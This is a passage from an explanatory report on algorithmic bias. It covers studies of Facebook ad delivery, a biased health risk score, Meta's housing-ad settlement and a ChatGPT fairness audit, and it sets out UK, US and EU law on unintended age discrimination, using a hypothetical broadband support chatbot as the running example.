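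The parallel with the chatbot has limits too. Women cost more to reach because other advertisers wanted to reach them, whereas the broadband company's older customers cost more to serve because they need more answers. The study also doesn't show that older people were expensive to reach. People aged 65 and over received only about 8% of the showings, which may be because fewer of them used Facebook, and the recommended bids for people over 55 weren't clearly higher than those for teenagers.

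Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious solution of giving men and women separate budgets, but Facebook rejected the adverts because its rules against discrimination didn't allow anyone to aim a job advert at one sex. A similar rule on age could stop the broadband company from reserving part of its budget for older customers. Publishing the system's code might not help either. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a regulator who read it would probably have found only an ordinary attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

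### Separating price from prediction

An advert might lose an auction because of price, but Facebook also favours adverts that it predicts each person is likely to respond to. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to separate the two causes. They spent more than $8,500 on adverts and always gave Facebook an audience that included both sexes.

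To test the effect of price, they ran identical adverts with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. Men made up 46% of Facebook's users in the United States, according to Lambrecht and Tucker's study, so a large budget brought the audience fairly close to the makeup of those users. Since only the budget changed, this is stronger evidence than the recommended bids that market forces can affect who sees an advert. Similarly, the gap between the broadband company's age groups closes when the company can provide more answers.

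Ali and colleagues tested the effect of prediction by keeping the budget and the intended audience the same and changing only the adverts' content. They ran the adverts at the same time, so competition from other advertisers should have affected them all equally. An advert about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, while one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women, a difference that came mostly from the pictures.

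The difference was there from the start, so Facebook does not appear to have been responding to early clicks from men by showing the bodybuilding advert to more of them. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although there had been no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

The researchers then made the pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square but a computer could still read the image. The ads were aimed at all adult users in the United States. Those with stereotypically male pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men, and those with stereotypically female pictures reached one that was about 45% men. The results were similar when the pictures were visible. People can't respond to a picture they can't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the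 images automatically and using the result to choose the audience.

The same thing happened with adverts for jobs and homes. The most skewed audience for lumber industry job adverts was 90% male and 72% white. Women made up as much as 85% of the audience for supermarket cashier adverts, and Black users made up as much as 75% of the audience for taxi driver adverts. For housing adverts, the share of Black users in the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%.

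Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's audience, so Ali and colleagues had to estimate it. They used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then looked at which regions the adverts reached. For the housing adverts, they repeated the test with the regions reversed, in case people in one area had different tastes in housing. About 10% of the adverts went to people outside the chosen regions, and the researchers couldn't estimate those people's race.

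In these job and housing tests, Facebook was optimising for clicks, and the people who lost out were those who never saw the opportunities. The researchers didn't select anyone by gender, and they used race only to build balanced audiences. They couldn't see whether Facebook's predictions used either trait directly or relied on data correlated with it. They also couldn't say how often real employers' adverts had the same problem, and they didn't report results by age.

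The broadband company could separate the same two causes in its chatbot. It could double the budget for a random sample of chats and see whether the gap between older and younger customers shrinks. If it doesn't, the company could keep the budget fixed and vary only the wording of the customer's messages, because the chatbot might be making a prediction from a phrase such as "Dear Sir or Madam" that a larger budget would not correct.

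### When past spending stands in for illness

Many US health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used program that gave each patient a risk score. The problem was that the score predicted the cost of the patient's care, which the health system used as a proxy for how ill the patient was.

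Two equally ill patients can have different health care costs. One who sees doctors regularly might cost $9,000 a year, while one who has trouble getting appointments might cost $6,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although they need the same amount of help. On average, the US health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it didn't use race.

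Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. When tested on past records, this version reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%.

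Changing the target removed most of the measured bias without a quota. But the calculations used past records and don't show how much healthier patients would have been with the extra help. The study also examined just one program, though the researchers considered it typical of the industry.

The health program gave extra help to people it expected to be expensive, while the broadband company avoids them. But the company could make the health program's mistake if it decided which customers to help by how much they had used the chatbot. The 74-year-old woman gave up before she understood her bill, so in the company's records she would look like someone who needed only a few answers, and the company might offer its more patient service to somebody else.

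### The attempt to correct Facebook's adverts

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing adverts. According to the Justice Department's summary, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected traits to decide who received the adverts. The two sides had already agreed to settle when the government filed the complaint, and the court approved their agreement six days later. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and to build what it called a Variance Reduction System.

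The system compares two sets of figures. The first is each group's share of all the adverts that Facebook recently showed to people eligible to see a particular housing advert. The second is the group's share of the showings of that advert itself. The variance is

½ × Σ |share among eligible users − share of actual showings|,

added up over the groups. If the shares should be 50% men and 50% women but are really 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. This is the fraction of showings that would have to move from women to men.

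*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system tries to reduce this variance. While an advert runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users. It doesn't receive any individual's gender or race, but it uses a numerical summary of each person to predict which change will bring the shares closer together.

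Meta and the government agreed on how many housing adverts had to stay within certain limits. For adverts with at least 1,000 showings, the targets were:

| Highest variance allowed | Adverts that must meet it for gender | Adverts that must meet it for estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

These limits allow a substantial gap. Men received 56% of the showings of the careers advert that Lambrecht and Tucker studied. If half the showings should have gone to women, the variance would have been about 6%, which is within the looser limit.

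Imana and colleagues found bigger problems in what the targets count, one being that they count showings rather than people. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives the example of a platform that shows an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the advert. The broadband company would make a similar mistake if it checked that older customers received their share of answers but not whether the answers solved their problems.

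The targets also give every advert the same weight, however many people it reaches. Suppose Meta runs 92 adverts with 1,000 showings each and eight with a million each. If it corrects only the small ones, 92% of its adverts meet the limit and it passes the looser target for gender, but the corrected adverts account for about 1% of the showings. Imana and colleagues point out that the settlement allows this, but they do not say that Meta has done it.

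The agreement also permits levelling down, since Meta can reduce the variance by showing an advert to fewer men without showing it to more women. Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical adverts, one with it and one without. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

They tested an alternative that divides an advert's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost advertisers less. This alternative is close to the solution that Facebook had not allowed Lambrecht and Tucker to use. The extra cost therefore came from how Meta had designed its correction, and a company that gives up on fairness because its first attempt is expensive may be giving up too early.

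The settlement does little for older users. Its binding targets cover only sex and estimated race, and Ebadolahi says the system doesn't protect against discrimination on any other basis. The housing law behind the case doesn't list age as a protected trait.

Even if the targets covered age, the system could disadvantage some older people, because when it measures the eligible population it gives more weight to people who have seen more adverts in the past 30 days. If older people used Facebook less often, the system would aim to give them a smaller share of the showings than their share of the eligible population.

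An outside company, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets, and had issued five reports by the end of 2024. Meta pays for this work and supplies the data. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse doesn't run test adverts or receive any information about costs, so its checks wouldn't reveal the problem they found in their own experiment.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit. When Meta agreed to the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would continue until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, so unless the court extended the agreement, it no longer requires Meta to keep the system running or submit to outside checks.

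### Fairness to the person using a chatbot

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) audited ChatGPT for OpenAI, which makes it. By "first-person fairness" they mean fairness to the person chatting, as opposed to someone the chatbot is asked to judge, such as a job applicant. This is the kind of fairness at stake for the broadband company's customers.

ChatGPT can store a user's name from earlier conversations, and at the time of the study it had the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first messages from real chats and generated new replies to them, changing only the name in ChatGPT's memory. The names suggested either a man or a woman, and one of four racial groups. A second language model compared the replies.

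In one example, a user asked for "5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the user's name was Ashley, but only 5% of the time when it was Anthony.

Such examples were rare. In a sample of 100,000 chats, the researchers found no statistically significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in well under 1% of replies on average, and were most common when users asked for stories. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview, all of which OpenAI has since replaced.

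The replies differed slightly in style. Replies to users with female names gave the simpler explanation in 53% of comparisons and were more concise in 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. Replies to users with male names were slightly more likely to elaborate on each point. Differences of this kind would matter to someone who needed a full explanation, but these were tiny. They are also uncertain, because the language model's judgments about features such as simple wording agreed only weakly with people's judgments. The agreement was much closer for harmful gender stereotypes.

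The audit didn't test age, but a company could adapt the method by using names that were popular in different generations. Eloundou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that language models associate names with age as well as gender and race. A company that knew its customers' ages could also put those ages in the chatbot's memory.

This would test whether the chatbot has a stereotype about older people, but not whether it serves them worse because of how they write or how much they ask. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name can't reveal bias that comes from people's different writing styles and topics. They also replayed only the first message of each chat. The first reply the 74-year-old woman received was as full as the 34-year-old man's, so the broadband company's chatbot could pass this test and still cut her short at her fourth question.

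## How the law treats unfairness that nobody intended

Even if an audit finds an age gap, the company may not have broken the law. In Britain, the 74-year-old woman might have a good claim even though nobody intended to harm her. In most of the United States she probably wouldn't, however large the gap, because federal age discrimination law hardly covers ordinary commercial services.

### The British test for a neutral rule

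Britain's *Equality Act 2010* applies to services for the public, paid or free. A provider must not discriminate by refusing or ending the service, in the terms it offers, or by subjecting the customer to "any other detriment". That phrase seems broad enough to include cutting a chat short. The ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults.

Suppose the woman challenges the two-answer limit as indirect discrimination. The test has four steps:

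1. The company applies a provision, criterion or practice to people of other ages too. The limit is the same for everyone.
2. It puts her age group at a particular disadvantage. In the model with 2,000 answers, it solves the problems of 40% of older customers and 90% of younger ones.
3. It puts her at that disadvantage. She needed more than two answers, so it does. An older customer with a quick question would have no claim.
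4. The company can't show that the limit is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

No step of a claim under the *Equality Act 2010* depends on what anyone intended. The Act lets an age group be any age or range of ages, so an older user could compare people over 70 with everyone else if that made the disadvantage clearer. Behaviour that the chatbot learned in training would be harder to challenge than a written limit, because she would have to show that it was a general practice and not one bad conversation.

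A claimant wouldn't have to explain why older people ask more questions. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates and candidates aged 35 or over were much less likely to pass, for reasons nobody knew. The court held that the claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not the reason for it.

Since January 2024, people outside the disadvantaged group have also been able to claim if a rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. A 34-year-old who needed six answers could therefore challenge the limit because of its effect on older customers.

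If the woman asks again because her memory or sight is poor, she may have a stronger claim as a disabled person, provided the impairment has a substantial and long-term effect on her daily life. The company must take reasonable steps to avoid putting disabled customers at a substantial disadvantage, and it can't charge them for those steps. It must also justify treating someone unfavourably because of something that results from a disability, such as needing a reply repeated, unless it couldn't reasonably have known about the disability.

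### What the company would have to justify

The company has to prove its justification. Courts generally ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the rule achieves it, whether a less harmful rule would work equally well, and whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. Saving money isn't enough on its own, but in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) the Court of Appeal accepted that an employer's need to live within its means could be a legitimate aim.

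"Solving as many problems as possible on a fixed budget" would probably count as legitimate too. Proportionality is the harder question, and the four policies differ on it.

| Policy | Likely type of discrimination | What a court might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Two-answer limit | Indirect | Does the company ever have answers to spare? |
| Cheapest first | Indirect | Could it help more older customers without lowering the total? |
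| Age forecast | Direct | Do 18 more solved problems justify cutting older customers' success rate from 40% to 9%? |
| Lottery | Probably none | |

For the "cheapest first" policy, the answer to the court's question is yes, because the company can guarantee older customers a 70% success rate without lowering the total. But it would then have to justify using age to put older customers who ask many questions ahead of younger ones who do the same.

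British law leaves some room for such help. Local Government Lawyer's *Ban on age discrimination in provision of services comes into force* quotes a government guide that describes libraries running "silver surfer" sessions to teach older people to use the internet. The guide treats these sessions as positive action, which an organisation must still be able to justify if challenged. A company could avoid needing that justification by offering a longer chat to anyone who asks, although polite customers like the woman with the bill might not ask.

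The government's guidance on the *Equality Act 2010* lists specific exceptions for financial services, age-related holidays and sport, among others, but not for broadband. A new statutory code for services from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, took effect on 5 August 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2026). Courts must consider any part of the code that appears relevant, as Baker McKenzie's *Updated EHRC services code now in effect* (2026) explains.

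### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

In James v Eastleigh Borough Council, the leading British case on motive, the council let Mrs James swim free at its pool but charged her husband 75p, although both were 61. Entry was free for people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council wanted to help people on pensions and was not hostile to men.

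ICLR's *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) records that the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled for Mr James by three to two on 14 June 1990. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the ruling made the council's intention, motive and purpose irrelevant. The crucial question was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and he would not have, because a woman of 61 swam free.

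Like the council, the engineer who put age into the forecast had an innocent motive. But the forecast treats a 74-year-old worse than it would treat the same person at 34, so it is direct discrimination unless the company can justify it.

The council's rule didn't mention sex either. It used pension age, which the law had set differently for men and women. How far this reasoning extends to other proxies matters a great deal for machine learning. Most lawyers treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that this is too narrow, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination.

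Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turn the idea into two tests for EU law. The first is "proxy capacity", whether the information an algorithm receives can stand in for the protected trait. The second is "proxy use", whether the algorithm uses it that way. The greeting "Dear Sir or Madam" probably lacks the capacity on its own, because some 34-year-olds write it and many 74-year-olds don't. But a model could identify age much more reliably by combining dozens of features of someone's writing. In the experiment with Llama, researchers read a user's apparent age from the model's internal numbers, which is the kind of evidence that could show capacity. When they changed those numbers, the replies changed too, which is closer to evidence of use.

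Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, define direct discrimination differently, as treating a person adversely and regarding that person's protected trait as a reason to do so. Under this definition, the age forecast is still direct discrimination, because the engineer chose to count age against people. A model that learned to react to greetings probably doesn't discriminate directly, unless a model can regard something as a reason.

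For race or sex, the choice between these accounts could decide a case, because a company generally can't justify direct discrimination. But the *Equality Act 2010* lets a company justify direct age discrimination if the treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", the same wording it uses for indirect discrimination. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a writing-style model discriminates directly and still agree about whether it is lawful.

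Courts can demand strong evidence for such a justification. HelpAge International describes a case about a university's compulsory retirement age. The employment tribunal accepted that four of the university's aims were legitimate, including fairness between generations. But it said that such extensive direct discrimination would have to be extremely effective at achieving those aims, and the university had no concrete evidence that it was. A court might also reject a company's defence of its age forecast if the company's evidence was 18 extra solved problems.

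Intention does affect the remedy. Under the Equality Act 2010, if a county court finds indirect discrimination in a service but is satisfied that the company didn't intend to discriminate, it must consider other remedies, such as a declaration that the company broke the law, before it awards damages. The woman might benefit more from a better chatbot than from a small payment.

### Disparate impact in the United States, and its weaker form for age

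The US doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. It hadn't shown that either predicted how well people did the work. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless business necessity justifies them.

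Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claimant first shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

A separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), protects people aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers in Mississippi challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger rises to officers with less than five years' service. About 66% of officers under 40 got rises of more than 10%, compared with 45% of those over 40. The Supreme Court held that the ADEA allows disparate-impact claims, but it ruled against the officers because the city's aim of matching what nearby police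 forces paid junior staff was a "reasonable factor other than age".

That defence is easier to prove than business necessity because it doesn't require the employer to look for a less harmful alternative. If the same rule governed the chatbot, the company could argue that the number of answers a customer needs is a reasonable factor other than age. It would have a good chance of winning even if it had never considered the policy that guarantees older customers a 70% success rate.

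The woman would probably never get that far. The ADEA covers employment, and the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers programmes that receive federal money. Federal law also restricts age discrimination in lending. But the section of the Civil Rights Act on hotels, restaurants and similar businesses doesn't list age. A broadband company that built rural lines with a federal grant might have duties under the 1975 law, which has its own exception for reasonable factors other than age. Some states go further, such as Michigan, whose civil rights law includes age in its rules for businesses that serve the public.

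### Mobley v. Workday

The most important current US case on age and automated decisions concerns hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He and others allege that Workday's AI discriminates against applicants aged 40 and over, and on the basis of race and disability.

One disputed feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and grades the match from "strong" to "low". The claimants have to prove that such tools disadvantage older applicants, whether or not the tools use age.

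The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the central question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them, was common to all of them even though they had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. She found the allegations substantial enough to proceed but did not decide at this stage whether they were true.

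Workday then argued that the ADEA's disparate-impact rule protects only people who already have a job. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). On 22 June she also let claims under California law proceed. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026), she relied on the allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from California. She also ruled that, under California's employment law, a supplier acting for an employer can be liable for its own conduct even if no court has found the employer liable, which could matter to companies that supply chatbots.

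In the latest ruling, on 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the question about job applicants, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court may eventually disagree with her.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In two filings on 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the claimants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained from Workday contain no ages. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

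Workday points out that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. But people join such a case because employers turned them down, so they would report mostly rejections from both groups even if the feature made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, young and old, with and without the feature.

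### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal employment discrimination law. When the case began, it backed Mobley in opposing Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed, and cited AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws. By that September, the EEOC was closing pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone, the Associated Press reported. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules on race discrimination in programmes it funds.

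The department went further on 9 June 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines under Title VII unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, sets out the three changes it wants:

- Employers should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
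- Claimants should have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity.
- Any alternative they propose should serve the employer's purpose equally well.

The office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to even out the numbers, so a rule against unintended discrimination would cause intentional discrimination. O'Neil (2026), in *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'*, welcomes the opinion as a correction of the law.

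Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates fear the Justice Department's position will make workplace discrimination harder to prove. That position would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, which could remove most of the protection against the unintended gaps that optimisation can produce. AARP, which represents older Americans, has defended disparate impact in Mobley's case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

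Each side has a point in the chatbot case. The 70% guarantee for older customers could meet even the office's strict test for an alternative. But the company could offer it only by sorting customers by age, which resembles what the office says the doctrine encourages. That objection is weaker for age than for race because the US Constitution restricts the government's use of race much more tightly. The opinion also interprets Title VII, which doesn't cover age.

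By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). On 29 October it revoked its guidance on hiring people with criminal records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*). The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September, about as many as the year before and part of a general decline.

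None of this repeals a statute or overturns *Griggs* or *Smith*. As of December 2026, older job applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims, as Mobley has, but they can expect little help from the federal government.

### European law and the right to reach a person

A 2000 EU directive bans direct and indirect age discrimination at work. For services, EU equality directives cover race and sex but not age. In 2008 the European Commission proposed filling this gap, but the proposal needs every member state's agreement and still hadn't been adopted by 2025. Older customers therefore depend mostly on national law. Germany, for example, bans age discrimination in mass-market contracts but allows different treatment for an objective reason.

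The EU's AI Act offers little protection against this kind of unfairness. Its strictest duties, including checks of training data for bias, apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not to ordinary support chatbots. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, from August 2026 under its original timetable. It bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a chatbot that leaves a billing question unresolved would rarely meet that description.

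A right to speak to a person may help older customers more. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers dealing with a chatbot ask for a human before they sign a contract. Spain went further in December 2025 with a customer-service law that covers telecoms companies and lets customers ask for a person instead of an automated system. It gave companies a year to adapt. Customers of any age have this right, but Spanish banks have also made a commitment specifically to older people. In 2022, they promised priority service for customers over 65 after a retired doctor's petition with the slogan "I'm old, not an idiot" gathered more than 600,000 signatures.

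The UK telecoms regulator, Ofcom, requires broadband companies to have policies for treating vulnerable customers fairly, and it names age as one possible cause of vulnerability. This gives older customers some protection but doesn't guarantee them a human adviser.

Such a right addresses the harm without requiring anyone to prove discrimination. It also gives the company a reason to let chats run longer, since a customer who gives up on the chatbot can insist on a call, which costs the company more. But the customer must know about the right and use it, and a long queue for the adviser could make it of little use.

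### Proving a gap that no customer can see

The woman with the bill has one transcript. To prove indirect discrimination, she needs to know how the chatbot treats older customers in general, and only the company has the other transcripts.

At a later stage, if she can prove facts from which a court could conclude that the company discriminated, the *Equality Act 2010* requires the company to prove that it didn't. A short reply to her fourth question probably isn't enough, since a 34-year-old might have got the same one.

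Under cheapest first, where the success rates are 93% for younger customers and 60% for older ones, she would need a random sample of about 25 people from each group to have roughly an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant gap. If older customers needed only 19% more answers than younger ones, as in the study of dictated prescriptions, the rates would be 93% and 86%, and she would need between 250 and 300 people from each group. A campaign group could recruit that many, but not by collecting complaints, because people who complain aren't a random sample.

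She could ask the company for information instead. Kelly-Lyth points to two articles of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. One entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the other requires safeguards for such decisions. Both mainly cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which may not include a short answer about a bill. Even a full explanation of how the chatbot chose her reply wouldn't include other customers' success rates.

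Cloisters' *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, by a group of barristers, also says data protection law is unlikely to expose many biased algorithms. It suggests that an algorithm's secrecy could help a claimant, and cites *Danfoss* (1989), in which the EU's top court considered an opaque pay system. The court held that if a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove the system was fair. But the claimant still needed those averages, and the chatbot's customers don't have comparable figures.

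The company may not have figures by age either, if its chat records contain no ages. That wouldn't protect it in principle, because indirect discrimination doesn't depend on what the company knew. In practice, nobody can calculate a gap between age groups without knowing who is in each group, as the dispute over Workday's data shows. The 15,000 people who joined that case can give their own ages, but they are all in the older group, so their records alone can't show how younger applicants fared.

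A broadband company could solve this more easily than Mobley's lawyers could. It may hold dates of birth elsewhere, perhaps from credit checks, or it could ask a random sample of customers for their ages. The GDPR's extra restrictions on sensitive data cover race and health but not age. However, a company that expects embarrassing results has a reason not to look, since it would be creating evidence for a claimant.

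Very few people make such claims. In *Over 45 and looking for a job*, Blackham (2026) estimates that older workers in Australia pursue fewer than 0.09% of potential age discrimination complaints. She proposes positive duties, which would require organisations to look for discrimination and deal with it before anyone complains. Britain already has such a duty for public bodies, which must consider equality when they design and run their services. This duty would apply to a local council's chatbot but generally not to a private broadband company's.
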